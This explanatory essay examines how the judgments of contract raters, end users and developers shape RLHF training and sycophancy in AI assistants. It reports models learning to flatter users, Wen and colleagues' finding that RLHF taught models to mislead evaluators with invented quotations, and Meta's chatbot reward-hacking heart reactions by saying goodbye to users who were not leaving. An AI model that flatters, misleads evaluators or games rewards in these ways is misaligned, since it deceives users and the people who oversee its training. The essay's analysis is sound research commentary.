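# Whose short-term judgment trains AI assistants: contract raters, end users or developers

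## Who supplies the judgments that train an AI assistant, and who decides how they count?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This alone does not make it helpful. It may respond to a question with more questions, because questions on web pages are often followed by others. The companies that build assistants therefore train the model further, and much of this training relies on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two or more answers to the same request and marks the best one. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

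An AI assistant learns to give the kinds of answers that the judgments reward. If people rate answers higher for agreeing with them, training pushes the assistant towards agreement. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a person's stated view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. A common diagnosis is that the training data favour what pleases in the short term, but this doesn't specify whose short-term judgment the data reflect. Three parties shape the data. A contract rater judges answers for pay, usually through a vendor and under written guidelines. An end user works with the finished product for their own purposes, and their clicks and other behaviour may become training data. The developer, the company behind the assistant, writes the guidelines, chooses which signals to use and how heavily to weight each one, and decides on the assistant's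 release.

### From a comparison to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT has since been superseded, but the steps used to train it are still the simplest introduction to the method.

OpenAI had people write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, the requests that people type, and trained GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, the model produced four to nine candidate answers, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yields between six pairwise comparisons, for four answers, and 36, for nine. Records of which answers people chose, rated or reacted to are called preference data.

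The comparisons train a second program, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. The assistant then answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human needs to read the answers at this stage. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 256,000 such rounds, on about 31,000 different prompts. A rater's choice therefore influences the scores of many answers that nobody has judged.

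Turning choices into scores takes a statistical model, and the usual one dates from 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, r, and ties the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

For example, a user might ask an assistant what it thinks of a business plan they have written. Answer A praises the plan, and answer B points out a hole in the budget. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same chance, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

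Training reverses this calculation. The developer has the raters' choices and needs the scores, so an algorithm adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices. The error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the chance that the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. If the praise scores 1 point higher than the criticism, a rater who picks the praise adds 0.31 to the error, and one who picks the criticism adds 1.31. If raters choose the praise in 73% of such cases, the difference settles at about 1. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a report from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a close match between predicted and actual choices for reward models trained only on comparisons about helpfulness.

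A close match means that the reward model has learned what raters choose, which is different from what is good for anyone. The formula also loses information. The 73% might come from 100 raters who all waver, or from 73 who always like praise and 27 who never do, and the formula treats both groups the same. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, adds that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions, which the score reduces to one. Developers train on raters' choices because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people want from an answer, so Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in.

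One more ingredient keeps the process in check. An algorithm that raised the score at any cost could end up with strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this is now standard. In the version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

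```
average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)
```

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of answers is from the old one's. The larger β is, the less the penalty matters. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model praises the business plan half of the time and criticises it the other half, and the score difference is still 1. At β = 1 the trained model praises the plan 73% of the time, the same rate as the raters. At β = 3 it does so 95% of the time. The developer sets β, and can therefore turn a leaning shown by about three in four raters into the answer that nearly every user receives.

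### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who were trying out earlier models on a web page called the Playground, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. Of the 33,207 prompts behind the reward model's training comparisons, customers wrote 26,584, or 80%, and contractors wrote the rest. In the last step, when the reward model scored the answers, every prompt came from a customer. Customers therefore had a large influence on what the model practised on, but no direct say in which answers won, because OpenAI gave the comparisons to contractors. Customers were also not quite the same people as end users. Some were building products for others, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on a platform, which those people may not want.

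OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to do the judging. They had to infer from the prompt alone what its author wanted, and they could skip a prompt if its meaning was very unclear. To limit costs, OpenAI gave most comparisons to just one contractor each, so those labels depended on one person's interpretation of the prompt.

The researchers' influence is harder to see in the data, and it began with hiring. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The researchers then wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness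 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values more broadly. This is a judgment about how the data was produced, because nobody retrained the model under different instructions to see how much its behaviour would change. They asked for more study of that effect.

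Training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so the contractors shared a standard, but on more than a quarter of comparisons the label depended on who was judging.

OpenAI also checked whether the model had merely learned the quirks of its 40 contractors. It hired a second set who had produced no training data. These held-out raters agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. In a related test the researchers split the training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tried them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the group they had not learned from, against 72.4% in the groups they had. (An appendix attaches the same two figures the other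 way round, which looks like a slip.)

So the preferences carry over from one contract rater to another, but neither test could show whether they carry over to users. The held-out raters came from the same vendors as the original contractors, though without the screening test, and both groups were paid to work on prompts whose writers they could not ask. Both tests would have come out the same even if people who write their own prompts liked reassurance more, or less, than hired readers do. Ouyang and colleagues called the held-out experiment preliminary and noted that broader groups of users remained to be studied.

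The word "principal" means different things in economics and in discussions of AI. In economics, a principal hires an agent to act for them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the labelling contract this way, with the company as the principal and the annotator as the agent who decides how much care to take. In discussions of AI, the principal is the party the model is supposed to act for. Contract raters supply labels but are not principals in that sense. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation told contractors, in borderline cases, to ask which answer they would rather receive if the task were their own. They were standing in for the user and could misjudge what the user would prefer.

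Developers now have more to decide than they did before. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its models are trained on reward signals from various sources, and that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. These signals can include end users' reactions, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which were a new signal in the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 for flattering people. The company decides how much this feedback counts relative to the other signals. It also decides whether to launch a model. Before a release, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and then decides how to interpret the results.

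### Did the judge write the question?

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues call this independent labelling and contrast it with author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

Anthropic's 2022 data are an example of the author-coupled kind. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model about any task that text could handle. At each turn, the worker wrote a message and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. In separate conversations, meant for training on harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Unlike OpenAI, it selected workers by spot-checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations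 were, without filtering on agreement. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected that the sample was a poor one.

These crowdworkers were authors, but they were not end users in the ordinary sense, because someone paid to think up conversations may ask about a business plan without having a business. Author-coupled labelling therefore covers authors in quite different situations, including those who have a stake in the answer and those who are writing for pay.

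ChatGPT's comparison mode occasionally shows users two responses to their own query and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes the trade-off in relying on these judgments. Users know best what they were asking and often know the subject better than a hired annotator would. But nobody pays them to be careful, and a company cannot insert test questions with known answers, as it can with hired staff, because it does not control what users ask.

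An independent labeller may misread what a question's author wanted, but is less likely to share a mistaken belief that the author built into the question. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled labels, which come from the person who wrote the question, make models more sycophantic than independent labels do.

### Four things that "short-termism" can mean

People who complain that assistants learn from short-term judgments may have any of four problems in mind.

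One problem is hurry, as when a rater with a quota reads two answers, picks the smoother one and moves on. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Hurry does more damage when it pushes raters' errors in one direction than when the errors are random. In Cai and Li's model of user behaviour, inattentive people choose at random. If 80% of attentive people would prefer answer A, someone who is only half attentive picks it 65% of the time. The preference for A is weaker, but enough data will recover it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses a worse case, in which raters who share working conditions may also share a state of mind, so their errors can lean the same way. Checks for disagreement between raters would not remove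 this bias, because the raters agree.

A judgment can also be short-sighted because it covers a single turn, however long the judge takes. Each round of InstructGPT's training consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward, so the score could not reflect whether the user came back an hour later with a worse problem. Anthropic's crowdworkers did see where a conversation went after each choice, but by then they had already recorded that choice. Giving raters more time would not remove this limit, because it comes from how the developer designs the task.

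An end user may also want immediate gratification. The owner of the business plan may have read both answers slowly and understood the point about the budget, but still want to hear that the plan is wonderful, because it is late and she meets the bank tomorrow. Her click correctly records what she wanted that evening. However, her immediate preference, what she chooses on first reading, may differ from her considered preference, what she would choose with more time, more information or knowledge of the consequences. A contract rater can hardly be short-termist in this way about somebody else's plan, though he may guess that she would enjoy the praise and reward it on her behalf.

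The last meaning concerns the company. A developer that needs this quarter's usage figures to rise may favour a model that people like immediately over one that serves them better over a year. Outsiders will find it hard to tell from the training process alone whether a developer has this motive. The A/B tests that OpenAI describes measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which a company can collect in a short trial. A company with long-term aims might use the same measures because it couldn't wait for slower ones before a launch.

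### One label, several possible causes

Preference data do not distinguish these cases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a preference label indicates which response someone preferred but not why. Suppose the data for the business plan favor praise over criticism. The plan's owner reads the same compliment whatever the reason. A contract rater may have skimmed both answers and missed the hole in the budget, in which case the label is a mistake even by the standard of the guidelines, and a more careful rater would have corrected it. If the owner chose the praise herself because she wanted encouragement, more care would change nothing, and a model that learns to praise her plans is giving her what she asked for, at least that night. Or the raters may have preferred criticism, but the company gave more weight to users' ratings because happy users come back. The flattery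 is then the company's choice, and better labels from the raters would not undo it unless the company also changed the weights.

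## What do contract raters reward when they judge quickly and one answer at a time?

When a contract rater prefers the answer that praises a business plan because he missed the hole in its budget, the obvious suspicion is that he was rushed. Companies seldom publish how much time raters get or what guidelines they follow, so most of what outsiders know comes from workers who spoke to reporters, leaked documents and lawsuits. People with a grievance are more likely to speak up, so their accounts are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

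### Deadlines, pay and instructions

In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation into the people who rate Google's AI products, many of them through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic (reposted in Casilli, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Ten of the raters complained of ever tighter deadlines, among other things (extract in Slashdot, *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*). One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work (quoted in ArnoldIT, *AI Has a Secret*, 2025). The raters earned $16 to $21 an hour (summary in daily.dev, *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*).

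Most people read 500 words in two or three minutes, so even the shorter limit of 15 minutes left some time to look things up, and it is longer than people took in the experiments described below. Whether it is enough depends on the subject, which Google's raters could not always choose. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Google had told GlobalLogic's raters to stop skipping prompts that needed specialist knowledge, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, these raters influence Google's decisions about its models more than the models' training.

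Other companies' raters describe similar pressure. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) cites journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers on AI-training platforms, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. A communications specialist interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* worked through a broker on a contract for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time for each task, and she and her colleagues lost their pay for any task that ran over. Under that rule, a rater who needs 20 minutes for a 15-minute task must either submit it unchecked or go unpaid.

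Pay varies widely with the rater's credentials and country. Infobae reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Companies commonly monitor both high-paid and low-paid raters. Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI companies, requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and a lawsuit in Texas alleges that the company watches their screens and deducts hours before paying them.

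Some raters take shortcuts. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors were fired for using a chatbot to do their work. Auditors of OpenAI's contractors treat unusually fast work as one sign of chatbot use, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

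Guidelines can also tell raters not to reward flattery. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people read real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times, contractors on the project score the replies partly on whether they are too sycophantic.

These contractors see real conversations, so they can learn more about the user than the many InstructGPT labelers who worked from isolated prompts. But a log ends when the user stops typing, so it may include the owner's thanks for the praise but not the bank's decision on her loan. The rater has to judge the answer without knowing its consequences.

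### How people read two answers before choosing

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters do with the text in front of them. They took 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and recruited 300 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person judged ten comparisons, so every pair of answers received three judgments. The screen blurred all the text except where the participant held the mouse, and the software logged which words they uncovered and for how long. A typical item, with the conversation so far and both answers, ran to about 350 words.

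Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked last at the answer they chose, which the researchers interpret as a final check before submitting. People also tended to skip the later parts of the answers. If the criticism of the business plan comes in the last paragraph, a rater may choose without having seen it.

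The data do not support using time, which companies can measure, as a sign of careful judgment. Participants who re-read answers agreed with one another more often, but long reading times went with lower agreement, likely because people linger over pairs that are hard to tell apart. These are correlations, and nobody in the study had a deadline, so we can't infer how the same judgments would change if a company halved the time. Participants also read on a blurred screen, which is unusual, although earlier work had found that the method tracks eye movements well.

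### What an overall score leaves out

Most training data record only which answer a rater preferred overall. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which flaws affect such judgments. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models that are now old. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

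Refusing to answer lowered overall scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered them much less. This smaller effect can mean that the people giving overall scores missed the errors, or noticed them but cared more about something else. It may also be partly statistical, because a regression tends to underestimate the importance of a flaw that is measured unreliably, and the people marking errors agreed less about facts than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

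A second experiment shows more directly how style can hide mistakes. Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to answer either with authority or with caution, collected judgments on 1,500 texts, and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when an answer sounded confident and smaller when it sounded hesitant. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their count is not perfectly neutral, but that alone probably doesn't explain the opposite results for cautious answers.

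Assertiveness and overall quality scores were also correlated (0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness could raise quality scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident. They found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other respects.

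For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions that need no special expertise. They deliberately had it put false facts in some versions, use bad grammar in others and cut some to half the length. Crowd workers, experts and two AI models then compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and work like the Bradley-Terry scores but on a larger scale.

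| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes only, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated the correct long answer only 66 points above the badly wrong one, which means it would win about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Among experts, it would win 83% of the time. Crowd workers also rated the long answer full of errors above the short correct one, which it would beat 58% of the time. Experts favoured the short correct answer 69% of the time.

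The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a practice called Floga, which combines yoga with playing the flute. Objecting to that advice takes no medical training, so lack of attention explains the crowd workers' mild response better than lack of knowledge does. Wu and Aji made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, while the experts took about two minutes per comparison. But the experts also held master's degrees or higher from English-speaking countries, and the study cannot separate the effect of their extra time from that of their education or commitment to the task. The experts also judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain than the crowd's.

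Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and GPT-4 to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 became a better judge of accuracy, but the crowd workers did not improve significantly. Asking for a separate accuracy rating does not help much if the rater does not check the facts.

### Training a model against judges who cannot check

If judges miss certain errors, a model trained on their approval could learn to make those errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment in which this seemed to happen. They trained small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing short programs, and compared how people judged each model before and after RLHF.

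The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to evaluate answers about the stories, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These evaluators saw the story, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and a correct decision doubled their pay from $1.50 to $3. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code.

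After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers about the stories before training and 65.1% after it. For the programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The abstract gives these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but those are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in both cases. A second version of the story experiment, with a different reward model, gave a similar increase, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

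The evaluators were just as diligent with the trained model. They used the full three minutes with both story models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model was better at inventing quotations and statistics to support a wrong answer, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory.

Hurried contract raters supplied none of the training signals, so these results don't show that hurried raters teach models to mislead. One reward model for the stories was trained on the judgments of people whom earlier researchers had told to do their best, without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers to their own prompts. For programs, the reward came from an automatic check of whether the code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which was meant to imitate the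 way people test code. Time pressure came only during evaluation, and it was the same for everyone.

The story task offers indirect evidence about the effect of time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, and even before RLHF they were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have made them wrong about 50% of the time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers, so people can answer these questions given enough time. But those people also worked together and did not see a model's persuasive arguments, so the gap cannot be attributed to time alone.

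*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found a more serious problem. According to their full critique, on ICLR Blogposts, the training software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model was given no story at all. Under these conditions a model can learn to sound right but not to be right, because it lacks the information and the reward model can't tell whether its answers are correct. When Chandna and colleagues ran one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

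Their correction is also incomplete, because they did not repeat the human evaluations and re-ran only one of the three set-ups, the one using Chatbot Arena data. They also tested the newer model with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their copy of the original. Something other than the missing text must therefore have contributed to the original result, although in their summary they attribute it entirely to the missing text.

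Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. This is a fair point about some rating work, but a rater with three minutes can still search for a name or read the relevant page, and the reward model could do neither. The experiment is best read as an extreme case in which nobody can check anything and only persuasiveness earns a reward. The human results still show how people responded to those particular models, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary contract rating does to an assistant.

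### Why more raters do not cancel a shared leaning

A company can make up for careless judgments by collecting more judgments, if the raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and each rater adds some random error. With 100 judgments, the recorded share will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50%, and with 10,000, within about half a point. The contractor who chose at random is a small problem of this kind, because his choices favour neither type of answer.

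A leaning that many raters share behaves differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a simple formula for the share of raters who end up choosing an answer:

```
recorded share = p + f × δ
```

The recorded share of raters who choose an answer is p + fδ, where p is the share who would choose it under ordinary conditions, f is the fraction of judgments affected by some other condition, and δ is how far that condition shifts the share. If p is 50%, one in five judgments is affected, and the condition adds 15 points, the recorded share is 53%. Collecting 10,000 judgments instead of 100 makes the company more confident in that wrong number without bringing it back to 50%.

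Training can enlarge even a three-point effect. The reward model would turn a 53% preference into a score difference of about 0.12. At β = 3, the setting that turned a 73% preference for praise into 95% in the earlier example, a model that began evenly split would then give the favoured answer 59% of the time.

This paper proposes that contract raters under sustained psychological stress, perhaps after reading disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. If so, their ratings would push assistants towards comforting people. The effect should be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness and close to zero on neutral questions, which would help to distinguish it from a general preference for warmth.

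This hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it but has not been confirmed. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people label violent or abusive material. By the paper's own account, there is no direct evidence of the same change in people who compare answers. One of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for answers that validate the user grows with exposure to disturbing content, which can only be tested with data that companies hold. Outsiders can look for the predicted style in published models, but a company might have chosen that style deliberately.

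However, raters can share a bias without being under strain, and there is better evidence for other shared biases. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study trusted confident answers too readily, and those in Wu and Aji's study preferred long answers to short ones. Adding more raters with the same biases would measure those biases more precisely but wouldn't correct them.

Raters who secretly use chatbots may make this worse. Wu and Aji measured agreement between pairs of judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 and Claude-1 scored 0.51 with each other, while no pairing that included people scored above 0.14. Those models are old, but if many contractors hand their work to the same few systems, a company may be getting the same opinion repeatedly instead of many independent ones.

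### How much of this is the raters' fault?

To isolate the effect of haste, an experimenter would have to give similar people the same answers under randomly assigned time limits, and none of these four studies did that. The Google raters who were told to rate specialist prompts anyway lacked expertise, and another ten minutes might not help a lawyer judge a medical answer. Wen and colleagues' programmers were competent and used almost all of their ten minutes, but they tended to rely on a few simple tests, which is at least partly a limit of skill. The clearest sign of carelessness is the crowd workers' tolerance of ten cups of coffee a day, but they differed from the experts in education and motivation as well as in time spent.

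Where haste does matter, it often results from terms the rater didn't choose. The client sets the time limit and pay rules, and the guidelines specify which aim takes priority when two conflict. A rater who skims because checking would cost her the fee is responding sensibly to those terms. The experts' results suggest that developers could buy more careful judgments, but experts cost more, so Wu and Aji sent them only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

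The charge is weakest on flattery, because a contract rater has no stake in somebody else's business plan. The experiments in this section measured how much raters tolerated errors and favored length and confidence. None compared answers that agreed with a user's opinion with answers that challenged it. A rater in a hurry might well prefer blunt, confident criticism of the plan to hesitant praise. OpenAI has said that its primary reward signal had been restraining sycophancy before the 2025 update. If contract ratings made up much of that signal, this would be consistent with contract raters having little reason to reward flattery.

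Quick judgments could still favour agreement indirectly. Suppose the plan's owner asks how to spend the profits from her first year, and the budget shows that there will be none. An answer that accepts her assumption and lists five good ideas looks complete and helpful. One that questions the assumption may look evasive to a rater who has not studied the budget, and refusal lowered overall scores more than any other flaw in Hosking and colleagues' study. The rater would then reward the answer that agrees with the owner without caring whether it pleases her.

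## What do users reward when they click reactions in a deployed product?

Unlike a contract rater, a user who asks about her own business plan enjoys hearing that it is wonderful, but she also knows better than any rater what she was asking for. A company that trains on its users' reactions gets labels that reflect both this knowledge and this weakness for praise, without paying for them.

The most detailed public account of this practice comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart emojis, and what happened when real users talked to them.

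### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

In Meta AI, users can press and hold an answer and pick a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts are most common when people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

Because so few answers earned hearts, Han and colleagues oversampled those that did, so that they made up one in ten of the million examples taken from real conversations. Each example held the user's latest message, up to ten earlier turns, the chatbot's answer and a label for whether that answer earned a heart. They trained a reward model on these examples to predict the chance of a heart. Given one answer that earned a heart and one that didn't, the model scores the first higher about 85% of the time.

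A response gets the label 0 whether the user hated it, loved it but closed the app without reacting, or never discovered the menu.

The heart model nevertheless predicted users' behaviour well. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and compared the model's average score for each version with the change in hearts when Meta tested that version on live users. The correlation was 0.95. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers left most of the data alone and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

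The chatbot's training combined three reward models. One was trained on annotators' comparisons to score helpfulness, one penalised unsafe answers, and the third was the heart model. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on hearts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
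|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The heart counts come from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The 28% rise amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million messages, but everyone who talked to that version got the new manner, including the great majority who never send a heart.

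The moderate version's gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send dozens. The aggressive version's interval, from about 19% to 37%, is further from zero, so widening it is less likely to make it include zero.

Han and colleagues found that the answers had become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. They were about as long as before, so this training did not just exploit the preference for longer answers that crowd workers showed in Wu and Aji's study. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

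Average scores from the helpfulness model on a fixed set of prompts fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These scores estimate what annotators would have thought of the answers and don't come from user reports. The percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. On the usual scale, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version would mean that annotators prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The share of unsafe answers to a set of risky test prompts rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one.

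### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People seem to leave a heart at the end of a conversation partly as thanks. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. After training, the chatbot said goodbye more often, including to people who were not leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressively trained version repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye.

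Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. They report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but in one conversation they chose to compare it with the baseline, the chatbot answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both heart-trained versions also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. For the owner of the business plan, asking whether her budget includes rent might be the most useful part of the answer.

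The trouble comes partly from the kind of label. A contract rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt, at the same point in a conversation. A heart is a reaction to a single answer, so a model trained on hearts has to compare answers from different conversations and moments. Farewells do well in that comparison because they occur when people are satisfied and about to leave, even if the farewell itself pleased nobody. The heart model received the earlier turns as input, so it might have learned that a goodbye is only welcome at the end. But the old chatbot presumably said goodbye mostly to people who were leaving, so the model would have had few examples of badly timed goodbyes to learn from.

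Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can be trained without paired answers. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But each label came from a person who had seen both answers to the same prompt, so good answers were no more likely than bad ones to come at the end of a conversation. The test therefore could not reveal the problem that later produced the goodbyes.

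Training on user reactions produced a chatbot that hurries to end conversations, which is odd if one expects such training to maximise the time people spend chatting. Han and colleagues suspected that the goodbyes might earn heart reactions while reducing longer-term engagement. Whether such a model is misaligned depends on whose wishes one compares it with.

### Coming back is not the same as being helped

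Meta had other signals, including thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user continued the conversation. Han and colleagues wanted one that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they then checked whether hearts were linked to retention. They counted a user as retained if the user was active between 8 and 14 days after their first day.

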